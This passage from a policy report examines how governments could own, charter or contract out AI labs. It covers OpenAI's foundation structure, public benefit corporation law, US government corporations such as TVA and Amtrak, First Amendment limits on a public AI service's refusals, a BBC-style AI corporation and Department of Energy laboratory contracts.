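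OpenAI began as a non-profit and turned its commercial operations into a PBC in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director of the company. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general confirms this power. Delaware's attorney general completed a separate review of the restructuring the same month.

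The memorandum also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to order changes to safety procedures. The committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over a single release. Normally, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model after an internal group has assessed the risks, and the committee must intervene if it wants to stop the release.

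Several of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

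OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about any of these powers. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The episode showed that the legal power to remove a chief executive can have little effect when the staff are willing to leave with him. A government that appointed the board would face the same problem. The episode did not test the safety mission, since an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about safety.

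The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it. American states supervise charities and can object when one gives up valuable assets. Delaware's PBC law gives attorneys general no similar role, so a lab that had never been a non-profit could have become a PBC without negotiating with any public official. OpenAI's charitable origins have probably benefited the public more than its PBC status has.

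### What changes if the state is the shareholder

If a PBC has one class of shares, what the state can do as a shareholder depends largely on the size of its holding. In a company with several classes, such as Anthropic, it depends more on which class the state holds.

A state with a minority stake normally elects no directors unless other shareholders support it or it bargains for a seat. At OpenAI, even a large minority stake would give it no directors, because the foundation appoints them all. But the state would become one of the few parties able to enforce the public benefit in court. The 5% of OpenAI that Altman discussed with the administration would exceed the 2% threshold for suing. At Anthropic, a stake of about $2 million would give the state the same right.

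The charter is of some use to a minority owner because it allows complaints about more than money. The state cannot rewrite it alone, but the other shareholders can. To stop them from dropping the benefit by a simple majority, the state would need either half the votes, the goal of Senator Sanders's bill, or a charter clause requiring a larger majority. If the charter required two-thirds, for instance, a holding of just over a third could block the change. A government that accepts a minority stake should probably ask for such a clause before a board seat, since the other directors can easily outvote a lone one.

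A state with a majority stake in an ordinary PBC can elect the whole board. It can then have the board propose an amendment to the public benefit in the company's charter, and approve the amendment with the state's own votes. The public benefit therefore lasts only as long as the government in power supports it. Private investors with enough shares could still sue, but they would be more likely to complain about too little profit than too little public benefit.

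PBC status is useful to a majority owner chiefly as a defence against those investors. Suppose a state-controlled lab sold its service to schools below cost. In an ordinary company, the directors would have to explain how this would eventually benefit the shareholders. In a PBC, they could answer that they had weighed the schools' interests against the investors' and decided in the schools' favour. The defence fails if the directors have a conflict of interest, which could easily happen when the customer is the government that appointed them. In the MPower case, the directors nominated by the lenders took no part in the vote, and a state's nominees would be wise to do the same when the lab sells to the state.

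A government could buy most of the shares in some PBCs without gaining control. Because of the cap on Class A votes, a government that owned half of Anthropic's Class A shares would have about a quarter of the general vote. The founders could outvote it, and it would choose no directors. Congress could pass a law that overrides these arrangements.

When the state owns all of a PBC, the PBC rules lose nearly all their force. The state elects every director and receives the statement due every two years. Only the state can sue the directors, and it could simply replace them instead. The directors must balance the public benefit against the owners' financial interests, but with no private investors, those interests are the state's own. The state can also rewrite or delete the benefit whenever it likes. The rules remain an instruction that may have some influence on managers, but no outsider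 can enforce it.

A state that wanted to limit its own control over the company could give some power to outside bodies. It might place 2% of the shares with a university or a consumer organisation, so that someone outside the government could sue. It might also give an independent trust the right to elect directors, as Anthropic did, or require the company to publish its statement and have an auditor check it. Each of these works only if the state cannot reverse it alone, so the outside body would need a veto over changes to the charter. A statute could fix the purpose more firmly than any charter, and a US federal agency would need a statute anyway to acquire a corporation.

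The last possibility is a single share, often called a golden share, whose holder can block certain listed decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer. It usually carries little or no claim on profits. The US government has one in U.S. Steel. The founders' and trustees' shares at Anthropic show that Delaware companies can attach great power to one share. A state's version might also include the right to appoint a director.

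The holder of a golden share could not sue over the balance unless it also bought ordinary shares, because one share in a large company is far less than 2% of it and a golden share has no market price. Its power to veto any amendment that removes or weakens the public benefit is more useful, although a veto, like export controls, cannot make a company build anything. The charter adds most under this arrangement, because neither the state nor the investors can rewrite it without the other.

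The table assumes a Delaware PBC with one class of ordinary shares and no special agreements.

| State's holding | Who elects the directors | Who can sue over the public benefit | What the charter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | The other shareholders, in practice | The state and other shareholders above the threshold | A ground for complaint, until a majority removes it |
| Majority stake | The state | The state and any private shareholders above the threshold | A defence for directors who put the public before profit |
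| Full ownership | The state | Only the state | Very little, since the owner can rewrite it |
| Single share with vetoes | The other shareholders, unless the share includes a seat | Other shareholders above the threshold | A commitment that neither side can remove alone |

### Bostrom's case for shares that anyone can buy

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) while people and governments around the world buy their shares. He prefers this to states owning AI labs outright. The companies could be ordinary corporations or public benefit corporations (PBCs). He thinks PBC status would give directors more freedom to put ethics before profit, though he notes that ordinary boards already have considerable freedom to do so in practice.

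The government of the host country, most likely the United States, would keep its power to regulate, including the power to block an unsafe product or stop development until a company met safety standards. It would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes, ideally in laws and treaties. Companies might also put data centres in several countries so that no single government could seize everything. Bostrom hopes that influential investors would defend these promises, and that rival states with a share in an American project would be less desperate to beat or sabotage it.

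He also argues that his model would be fairer to the world than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The formula is G = 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve showing the fraction of the total held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%.

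For the national project, Bostrom assumes that all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then climbs in a straight line to 1, so the area under it (B) is a triangle of 0.021 and the Gini coefficient (G) is about 0.96. For his own model, he starts from the Gini coefficient of world wealth, about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general, so he puts the figure for share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal than the national project. He expects taxes on AI profits, which many countries would collect, to widen the difference between the two models.

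The result depends heavily on who is included. If Americans held equal stakes in a national project, the Gini coefficient among them would be zero, whereas Bostrom notes that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares. His comparison is a good reply to the claim that an American takeover would be fair to humanity, but it is much less relevant to a government deciding how to serve its own citizens.

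Bostrom acknowledges that assuming equal stakes for all Americans favours nationalisation. He doubts that a national project would stay under democratic control, and notes that Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project when he was vice-president. But Bostrom's figure for open investment is also generous, because it assumes that influence is proportional to shares, which is not the case at Anthropic. Seven founders control 50.1% of the general vote there and everyone else shares 49.9%, which roughly halves B. Even if the public's shares were spread around the world as Bostrom assumes, the coefficient for votes would be between 0.95 and 0.96. By his measure, votes at Anthropic are about as unequal as influence over a nationalised American lab would be.

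Bostrom's model allows for shares with different voting rights, but he says both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. Anthropic's flotation spread only the profits. Foreign governments can now buy a financial interest in a leading lab without gaining much say in what it does.

Other governments could sue a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law for neglecting its mission, but they would first have to buy enough shares to meet the threshold for suing. They would then have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or made a decision that no sensible person would approve. Bostrom therefore overstates what PBC status would do for these governments when he lists lawsuits and buying shares as separate ways to influence a PBC that neglects its mission.

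The model allows a state to own part of a lab. Bostrom expects sovereign wealth funds to buy shares and suggests capping any one country's stake at perhaps 20%. He thinks some public ownership would reduce resentment among people who feel left out. Taking a half stake through a special tax, however, would break the promises on which the model depends. Private investors would provide most of the money, which he considers a major advantage over a national project. In exchange, the company would decide what to build and whom to serve.

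## How do corporations created by a government work?

A government that wants to decide what an AI lab builds and whom it serves, without running the lab as a department, can create a government corporation. Only a new statute can change the corporation's purpose. The United States has used government corporations, or similar organizations, to sell electricity, run passenger trains, launch satellites and enrich uranium, with very uneven results.

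### The federal rulebook

*Federal Government Corporations*, a 2011 overview from the Congressional Research Service, counted 17 government corporations that were meant to earn roughly what they spent. They ranged from the Postal Service to Federal Prison Industries, a small body inside the Department of Justice.

The main federal law on government corporations is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, now a chapter of Title 31 of the U.S. Code. Under it, an agency may establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorises it, so a president could not turn a lab into a government corporation by executive order. The federal government has no general incorporation law like those of the states, so Congress would have to design an AI corporation from scratch, including its purpose, board, borrowing powers and exemptions from other laws.

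The Act defines two kinds of government corporation by listing them: wholly owned ones, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Export-Import Bank, and mixed-ownership ones. The mixed-ownership list consists almost entirely of financial bodies, such as the Federal Home Loan Banks, whose member banks hold the shares. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government has tended to avoid sharing ownership with private parties since an 1819 Supreme Court ruling called the practice into question. The recent purchases of company shares depart from that tendency.

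Each year, a wholly owned corporation sends the president a "business-type budget" with forecasts of its income, spending and borrowing, and the amount of money, if any, it needs from Congress. The president can change the budget before sending it to Congress. Congress can limit how the corporation uses its funds, but seldom does. Unlike most agencies, a corporation can spend what its customers pay and make commitments that last several years. This would suit an AI lab, which has to order chips and electricity long before it can use them.

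Before a U.S. government corporation sells bonds to the public, the Treasury secretary must set the interest rate, price, timing and other conditions, under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 91—Government Corporations* (2017). Some corporations borrow from the Treasury's Federal Financing Bank instead. An AI corporation could therefore raise billions without a yearly vote in Congress, but it would need the executive's cooperation unless its own statute provided otherwise. An inspector general or outside auditor must check its accounts annually, and it must report to Congress within 180 days of the end of its financial year.

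A government corporation remains subject to every law that governs agencies unless Congress exempts it. Congress finds it politically easier to exempt corporations than ordinary agencies from pay limits and freedom-of-information rules, which is one reason the form is popular. The exemptions follow no common pattern. When GAO, the audit office of Congress, surveyed these corporations in 1995, it asked each one about 15 statutes covering matters such as disclosure, staffing and procurement. The Tennessee Valley Authority hires outside the normal civil service system and paid its chief executive about $10 million a year in the early 2020s. An AI corporation would have a good case for similar freedom over pay and for faster procurement of chips, but a much weaker case for an exemption from disclosure.

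Suppliers also find a corporation easier to deal with than an ordinary agency. Most government corporations can sue and be sued in their own names, so a cloud company with an unpaid bill could sue and usually collect promptly. A dispute with an agency takes longer to resolve, and the supplier may have to wait for Congress to provide the money.

In 1948 President Truman recommended using government corporations for programmes that earn revenue, can at least potentially support themselves, and carry out many business transactions with the public. Selling inference to schools, businesses and public offices would meet these criteria, but a free chatbot or safety research that nobody pays for would not. Congress has often ignored Truman's advice. For example, it created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had almost no income of its own, to distribute federal grants to radio and television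 stations. The corporation began to close in August 2025, soon after Congress took back its funding.

The federal system's main weakness is its supervision of government corporations. The president's budget office once had specialists who oversaw them as a group, but that capacity was largely gone by the 1970s. Congress divides oversight among committees by subject, and members pay little attention to corporations that hardly affect the budget unless they see signs of financial trouble or wrongdoing. An AI corporation could cause serious harm while its accounts looked healthy, so its statute would need to provide for technical inspection in addition to the ordinary audit, which covers only money.

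Experts also disagree about boards. Marshall Dimock argued in 1949 that a separate board helps a corporation to succeed. Harold Seidman, another specialist in public administration, replied that private companies have boards because several owners need representation, whereas a government corporation has one owner. In 1981 the National Academy of Public Administration advised replacing most governing boards with a single administrator, to make clear who could give orders. That advice is sensible for a corporation that insures crops, but an AI service that millions of people consult about politics is better off with a board, because some distance from the president is worth some confusion about who is in charge.

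### New York's public authorities

States use public authorities in a similar way. In New York, the legislature must pass a special act to create one that can both borrow and charge for its services. New York law calls such a body a public benefit corporation because any profits go to the public, whereas a Delaware PBC can pay its profits to shareholders. The governor nominates the board members of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), some on the recommendation of New York City's mayor and county leaders, and the state senate confirms them.

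Authorities are popular with politicians partly because they can borrow without voter approval. New York's constitution requires a referendum for most of the state's own long-term borrowing, but authorities can sell bonds backed by fares, tolls or other income, and the state is not liable for their debts. A state or city could pay for an AI computing centre this way if the centre had reliable customers.

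Such an authority can become very independent. Robert Moses ran New York's Triborough bridge authority from the mid-1930s until 1968 and used its toll income to keep building, with little control by elected officials. Promises to bondholders helped protect this income. In 1977 the Supreme Court stopped New York and New Jersey from repealing a promise to bondholders that limited how much their jointly owned Port Authority could spend on railways. If an AI authority promised its subscription income to lenders, a later legislature might find it equally hard to make the service free.

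### Four corporations and what became of them

Congress has combined public and private features in several ways in the corporations it has created. Of the four described below, only the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and, before its sale, the US Enrichment Corporation (USEC) were wholly owned government corporations in the ordinary sense. Congress declared in the statutes that created Amtrak and Comsat that neither was a government agency.

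| Corporation | Created by a law of | Who chose the directors | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVA | 1933 | The president, with the Senate's consent | Electricity sales of about $12 billion a year, and up to $30 billion of debt | Still public, supplying about 10 million people |
| Amtrak | 1970 | Mostly the president | Fares and federal grants | Still running, without ever making an annual profit |
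| Comsat | 1962 | Shareholders chose 12 of 15, the president three | $200 million from a share sale in 1964 | Lockheed Martin completed its purchase in 2000 |
| USEC | 1992 | The president, then shareholders after 1998 | Privatisation raised an estimated $1.9 billion | Bankrupt in 2014 |

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is the usual model for people who want AI to become a public utility. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, writes that only about 10% of rural Americans had electricity in the 1930s, largely because private companies refused to serve places that weren't profitable enough. The companies repeatedly sued the TVA and built "spite lines" only to block rural cooperatives, but the TVA still brought power to much of the region. It also displaced more than 15,000 people to build Norris Dam in Tennessee. Landowners received some compensation,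 but sharecroppers and tenant farmers got nothing.

Taxpayers paid for the TVA's early dams. In 1959 Congress allowed it to finance its power business by selling bonds, and since 1999 it has received no regular appropriations. It no longer has to seek money from Congress each year, but this arrangement depends on protection from competition. The 1959 law set a boundary, known as the fence, beyond which the TVA may not sell power, and later legislation made it hard for rivals to sell inside the fence. An AI corporation could not expect a similar territory. Its customers could switch to a private model within minutes, so its income would be much less certain and it would have to pay higher interest on its bonds.

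Bad forecasts can hurt even protected customers. In the 1960s and 1970s, the TVA planned 17 nuclear reactors because it expected demand to keep growing fast, but it finished only seven. Customers paid for the abandoned ones through their bills, and by the mid-1990s the corporation's debt was close to its legal limit. A public lab that built data centres for demand that never came could face similar losses, but its customers could leave, so taxpayers would probably have to cover them.

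The TVA's nine part-time directors serve staggered five-year terms, but in practice this gives little protection against a new president replacing them all at once. In 2025, President Trump dismissed enough of them to leave the board without a quorum.

Amtrak began running most of the country's long-distance passenger trains in May 1971, when private railways were losing heavily on them. Congress gave it $40 million and some loan guarantees, and expected it to become profitable, but it never did. A 1997 law required it to cover its operating costs within five years, and it missed the deadline. It came within about $30 million of covering them in 2019, before the pandemic reduced ridership, and its adjusted operating loss in 2024 was about $700 million. The 2021 infrastructure law granted it $22 billion, mostly to replace old equipment and repair track.

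These losses come at least partly from Congress telling Amtrak to operate like a business while paying it to run unprofitable routes. Amtrak's busy trains between Boston and Washington normally earn more than they cost to run. Its long-distance routes lose money, but they pass through many states whose senators want to keep them. An AI corporation would face the same conflict if it had to break even and also provide cheap tutoring in languages with few speakers. Its statute should name the services expected to lose money and fund them separately, so that people can tell whether a loss comes from the public mission or from bad management.

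Comsat is a closer match for a frontier lab, because Congress founded it to develop a new and expensive technology. It had a monopoly on American access to Intelsat, the international satellite network, and in 1965 it put the first commercial communications satellite into high orbit. Private investors supplied the capital: telephone and telegraph companies bought half of the original shares, and the general public bought the rest. The company succeeded commercially, and the state did not have to pay for it or run it.

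The three Comsat directors appointed by the president had little influence. They could not outvote the other 12, and the statute gave them no special powers or duties. The government had more influence through the communications regulator, which supervised Comsat's prices and borrowing, and through its control of foreign negotiations. When the monopoly became hard to defend, Congress lifted the limits on who could own the company, and Lockheed Martin bought it. A few public directors on the board of an AI lab would probably have just as little influence unless they had vetoes or rights to information.

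The sale of the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) shows how much a government can lose when it privatises a corporation. In 1993 USEC took over uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio from the Department of Energy. Congress intended to privatise it, and its shares went on sale in July 1998. But the government still wanted it to carry out foreign policy. Under an agreement with Russia, USEC bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, at prices above the market rate, according to the Congressional Research Service. By October 1999 the company was asking Congress for relief.

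The department had also given USEC the right to develop a laser enrichment technology on which taxpayers had spent more than $2 billion. In June 1999, less than a year after the sale, USEC's board decided that the technology was not commercially viable and cancelled the project. Energy officials were dismayed, but the directors of a private company are entitled to cancel a project they consider unprofitable. USEC closed its last large enrichment plant in 2013, filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. For some years afterwards, a European group owned the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States.

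Some privatisations turn out better. Congress created Conrail in 1976 from seven bankrupt railways, spent about $8 billion on it and sold it about a decade later for roughly $2 billion, but the north-east regained a working freight railway. A profitable freight company would supply what Conrail's customers wanted anyway, whereas USEC's new owners had no commercial reason to overpay for Russian uranium. A government that sold a public AI lab could not expect the buyer to continue safety research or serve unprofitable users voluntarily. It would need contracts that paid for the work, or a right to take back the models and computers if the buyer stopped.

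### When a refusal counts as the government's

The First Amendment protects speech only from the government, so a private lab can refuse to write an attack on the president, or a defence, without violating the user's First Amendment rights. Whether the amendment would restrict a state-controlled AI corporation depends largely on two Supreme Court cases about Amtrak.

Michael Lebron, an artist who made displays about public issues, contracted to put one on the Spectacular, a very large billboard in New York's Penn Station. Quimbee's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* explains that Amtrak, which owned the billboard, had the right to review the display first. The display attacked the Coors brewing family for supporting right-wing causes, and Amtrak rejected it as political. Lebron sued, and Amtrak answered that it was a private company under its governing statute.

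The Supreme Court ruled for Lebron by eight votes to one in February 1995, according to Ballotpedia's *Michael A. Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a government cannot escape its constitutional duties "by simply resorting to the corporate form". A corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Congress can decide whether such a corporation is an agency under ordinary statutes, but it cannot exempt the corporation from the Constitution by declaring that it is not a government agency.

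*Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) extended this reasoning beyond individual rights. Congress had told Amtrak and a federal regulator to write performance standards for passenger trains together. Freight railways, which own most of the track, objected that a private company may not help regulate others. The justices held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose too, noting that the government held most of its stock, appointed most of its board, set many of its goals and paid it large subsidies.

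The railways had more success when the case went back to the lower court. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Amtrak could not regulate companies with which it competed for the use of track, because it had a financial interest in the result. Two years later the court removed an arbitration clause that had let Amtrak get standards adopted over the regulator's objection, but left the rest of the law in place. These rulings matter for plans to have a public lab write safety rules for the whole industry. The lab could probably offer advice, but an independent regulator should make the final decision.

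The table applies the *Lebron* conditions to different ways of organising an AI lab. Only the first answer is settled law.

| Arrangement | Would the First Amendment bind the lab? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New federal corporation, with most directors permanently chosen by the president | Yes | *Lebron* |
| Existing lab that the government buys outright and keeps | Probably | Congress did not create the company, but would have to pass a law to acquire it |
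| Corporation like Comsat, with a few public directors | Probably not | The government does not choose a majority |
| Lab that the government rescues and plans to sell | Probably not | Lower courts treated the mortgage company Fannie Mae as private while the government temporarily controlled it |
| Company half-owned under Senator Sanders's bill | Uncertain | Congress did not create the company, and control of the board would be shared |

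Officials still could not freely dictate a lab's answers if the lab were legally private. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech.

If the First Amendment binds a lab, two well-established rules could apply. The government may choose its own message when it speaks for itself, but when it regulates what private people say, it may not favour one viewpoint over another, even on public property that it has not opened to general debate. No American court appears to have decided which rule covers the answers of a public AI service, so any conclusion must be inferred from older cases.

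A public lab would like courts to treat each of its model's answers as the government's own speech, because it could then train the model to recommend vaccination and refuse to argue against it, just as a health department may print leaflets that present only one side. Treating answers this way is plausible for a chatbot that explains a ministry's policies. It is much less plausible for a general assistant that drafts whatever its users ask for, because nobody would mistake a student's essay for the government's opinion. In 2017, the Supreme Court similarly declined to treat trademarks as government speech merely because a federal office registers them.

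The Supreme Court has given public libraries and state broadcasters some discretion over content, within limits. In 2003 it upheld a law that required public libraries to filter online pornography if they wanted certain federal funds. Several justices stressed that adults could ask a librarian to unblock a page or turn the filter off. In 1998 the court allowed a state-owned television network in Arkansas to leave a minor candidate out of a debate because the network had based its decision on his level of public support, not his opinions. By analogy, a public AI service could make reasonable choices about what to offer, but it should be able to explain them without reference to anyone's viewpoint. It would also be wise to let users appeal refusals.

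Users would argue that the service is a place for their own speech. If a court agreed, the limits on the corporation would be tighter. New York's MTA had a rule against advertisements that demeaned people on grounds such as race or religion. A federal court struck it down in 2012 because it singled out particular kinds of insult. After losing another case in 2015, the MTA banned all political advertisements. In Lebron's case, the appeals court held on remand that Amtrak's refusal was lawful because the company had kept all political advertising off the Spectacular.

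These cases suggest that a broad refusal can be legally safer than a narrow one. A public AI service that declined all requests for campaign material would have a fairly strong legal position. One that wrote jokes about one party's leader but refused to write them about the other's would be hard to defend under every theory except government speech. A filter for instructions on making biological weapons would probably be upheld under any of the theories, because it serves a very strong public interest and does not depend on the user's opinions. Rulings on filters for hateful or misleading content are the hardest to predict. Private labs often change these filters without explaining much, and a public lab that did the same would probably face a good deal of litigation.

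A public lab might avoid lawsuits by refusing to discuss politics at all, which would make it a poor replacement for private services. But if the lab is a government corporation, the law offers at least a partial remedy if officials dictate a model's answers, as Thierer fears. Users of a private lab that quietly gave in to official pressure would first have to discover the pressure and then prove it.

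### A BBC for artificial intelligence

Britain uses a different method to keep a public corporation independent of ministers. The BBC exists under a Royal Charter, which sets out its mission and governance, and an agreement with the government adds detail. Brandon Jackson proposed a "British AI Corporation" on roughly the same model in a collection of essays on AI governance published by Chatham House, a London research institute (Krasodomski, Jones et al., 2024).

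Jackson starts from public distrust, citing polling in which only 18% of British people trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly and only 14% trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. The corporation he proposes would have a charter committing it to build AI that strengthens fairness, honesty and creativity. The government would give it preferential access to public computing centres and about £250 million to start, which would pay for hundreds of experts at market rates for several years. After that, most of its income would come from people and organisations using its products. It would compete for government contracts, pay museums and other cultural institutions for their data, and charge more for features that made society less fair, or switch them off.

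He credits the early BBC's success partly to its cut of every radio set sold, which tied its funding to growth. This is true of its first years, but the BBC was then a private company owned by radio manufacturers. It became a public corporation under a charter in 1927, and its independence since then has rested mainly on the licence fee, which households must pay to watch live television whether or not they like the BBC's programmes. A corporation funded by usage would have more reason to please its customers and less reason to tell them what they didn't want to hear. It would also lose revenue if it switched off a popular feature for the sake of fairness.

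The BBC's record shows that a charter can protect an institution from ministers on particular decisions. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the BBC broadcast the opposition leader's attack on the war despite government pressure. It has also had considerable freedom to refuse material. In 2003, Britain's highest court upheld the BBC's refusal, on grounds of taste and decency, to show an anti-abortion party's election broadcast that contained graphic images. An American government corporation might have found that refusal harder to defend.

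Ministers have more influence over the institution as a whole, because they control its charter, several of its board appointments and the level of the licence fee. The current charter expires on 31 December 2027. The UK government's *Britain’s Story* (2025), a consultation paper on the next charter, accepts that the BBC would cease to exist then if no new charter replaced it, and acknowledges concerns that the end date creates an opportunity for political interference. Ministers can also apply pressure before then. Parallel Parliament's *Public Service Broadcasting (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2021) records a peer's unease about a tweet by Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible for the BBC. After an inquiry found serious failings at the BBC, Dowden tweeted that the government would use the charter's mid-term review to consider whether the BBC's governance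 needed further reform.

There is a democratic argument for such reviews. The UK government's *A Review of the Governance* (2016) recommended measures to promote the BBC's independence, but held that a public corporation with privileged funding must answer to Parliament and that the government has a legitimate role in renewing its charter. The same would apply to a public AI lab, whose technology could change completely within a ten-year charter.

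Appointments to the BBC's board are harder to justify. The government chooses the chair and four of the other 13 members. Richard Sharp, who became chair in 2021, resigned two years later after an inquiry found that he had not properly disclosed his part in arranging a loan for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who had chosen him. The Media Reform Coalition (2026), a campaign group, reports that 43% of 872,000 respondents to a BBC survey thought the corporation was effective at being independent of government. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the result may not represent the whole country. In October 2026, a committee of MPs called for an end to political appointments to the board (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026).

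The BBC has asked for a charter without a fixed end date and a more transparent way of choosing its board. The Media Reform Coalition, a campaign group, argues in *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) that ministers must also give up their powers over appointments and funding. The history of the licence fee supports its case. In 2015 the government made the BBC take on the cost of free licences for people over 75, and in 2022 it froze the fee for two years. Income from the fee has fallen by more than 30% in real terms over a decade. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he had still not decided how to reform the fee (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*).

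Jackson's plan to fund the AI corporation from product income would keep it out of these negotiations if it earned enough. He does not explain who would appoint its board. This is a serious gap because ministers could influence the corporation through its directors even without giving it more money. The starting sum is also small. It might pay for useful products built on open-weight models, but training frontier models would soon require more government money.

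## How would an agency or a national laboratory run an AI lab?

A lab funded mainly by the government has less need for a corporation's freedom to sell and borrow. The government could keep such a lab inside the executive branch and staff it with civil servants. Or it could own the site and equipment and pay a university or company to run the lab. The choice affects how fast the lab can hire, how directly officials can give it orders, and whether it may serve the public.

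### Civil servants or a contractor's staff

The United States already has a small AI body staffed by civil servants, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and works on standards. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. The commerce secretary can reshape it quickly, as he did in June 2025 when he changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus towards security and competitiveness. A House bill would write the centre into law.

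An agency's officials can use the government's own authority to refuse an export licence or write a binding rule, whereas a contractor's employees can only advise those officials. But an agency has to recruit through the civil service. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, says that federal rules slow CAISI's hiring and limit what it can pay.

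A government-operated laboratory employs people on the same terms, but has its own site and a lasting research mission. Most federal laboratories are of this kind, according to a presentation from Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia. Of the 17 Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories, only the National Energy Technology Laboratory is government-operated. Contractors run the other 16 as GOCO laboratories.

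Because the contractors' scientists are not federal employees, they can consult for industry, join start-ups that use the laboratory's technology, and claim copyright in their work. Work that federal employees produce as part of their jobs has no copyright in the United States, so if civil servants wrote a public lab's code, anyone in the country could copy it once it was released. That would suit a lab committed to openness but not one that hoped to sell licences.

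The contractor model dates from the Manhattan Project, which needed leading scientists quickly. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* explains that Congress kept the model after the war through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Department of Energy (2021) credits the model with much of the laboratories' lasting vitality, though the department is not a neutral judge of its own system.

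### How the Department of Energy runs a laboratory

At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, for example, the US Department of Energy sets the mission, and the University of California supplies the staff and management and looks after the government's buildings and equipment. Their agreement, *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, describes the results the department wants and leaves the methods to the university. It does not guarantee money for any particular project, and the department or another sponsor must authorise each one.

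At Jefferson Lab, the Department of Energy provides land, buildings and equipment that it owns or leases, and reserves the right to open some of them to other users. A government that set up an AI lab this way could keep the chips and the data centre when an operator left. The contract would also need to specify who owned the model weights, which are neither buildings nor equipment and would probably be worth more to a departing operator than either.

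Congress votes most of the money for the department's research programmes, and the laboratories receive it through their contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024) puts the 2024 appropriation for that office, which oversees ten of the laboratories, at $8.24 billion. The department commits funds to each contract for approved work, and under the Code of Federal Regulations the operator may not spend more than the total committed. An AI lab that suddenly needed more chips would therefore have to wait for the department, and perhaps Congress, to provide more money.

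The department reimburses the operator's costs and pays it a fee. For running Berkeley Lab, the University of California can earn at most $10.9 million a year, about 0.9% of an estimated cost base of $1.23 billion. The university takes little financial risk and makes little profit. This arrangement may appeal to a university or a non-profit, but a company that could sell its own AI services would need reasons other than profit to want the contract.

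The operator's fee depends on a yearly report card. The Department of Energy's *Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2025) for Jefferson Lab has eight goals. Three cover science and research facilities, one covers leadership, and four cover operations: safety and the environment, business systems, buildings, and security. A B+ means the operator met expectations. The department also picks "notable outcomes" each year, and an operator that misses one gets less than a B+ on the related objective.

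To work out the fee, the department first combines the grades into a score for science and a score for operations. Leadership counts for a quarter of the final science score. It then calculates:

Fee earned = fee available × science percentage × operations multiplier

Jefferson Lab's operator could earn up to $3,345,296 in 2025. If it scored 3.3, a B+, for both science and operations, the science score would entitle it to 91% of that amount and the operations score would multiply the result by 100%. The operator would then earn about $3.04 million, only about $300,000 less than with top marks.

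The grades have more influence through the length of the contract. A typical contract for an Office of Science laboratory lasts five years, and the operator can earn up to 15 more through good performance. In October 2025, Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, amended its contract so that the operator no longer needs a minimum grade on every science and operations goal to earn extra time. Good science can now make up for a poor grade elsewhere. An AI lab's contract should still require minimum grades in both safety and security for an extension, because an excellent model would not make up for weak security.

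The department can also change what it grades partway through the year. In January and February 2025, it removed a diversity objective and related wording from Jefferson Lab's plan. Officials could use the same method to tell an AI lab to stop valuing a particular kind of safety research, without asking Congress or replacing anyone.

Much of the evidence for the grades comes from the laboratories. Berkeley Lab (2026) describes how its divisions help document the year's achievements and risks before the department sets the grades. The department also does its own checks. To do this well at an AI lab, it would need people who understood frontier models, or it would have to accept many of the operator's claims without verifying them.

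### Replacing the operator, or stopping the work

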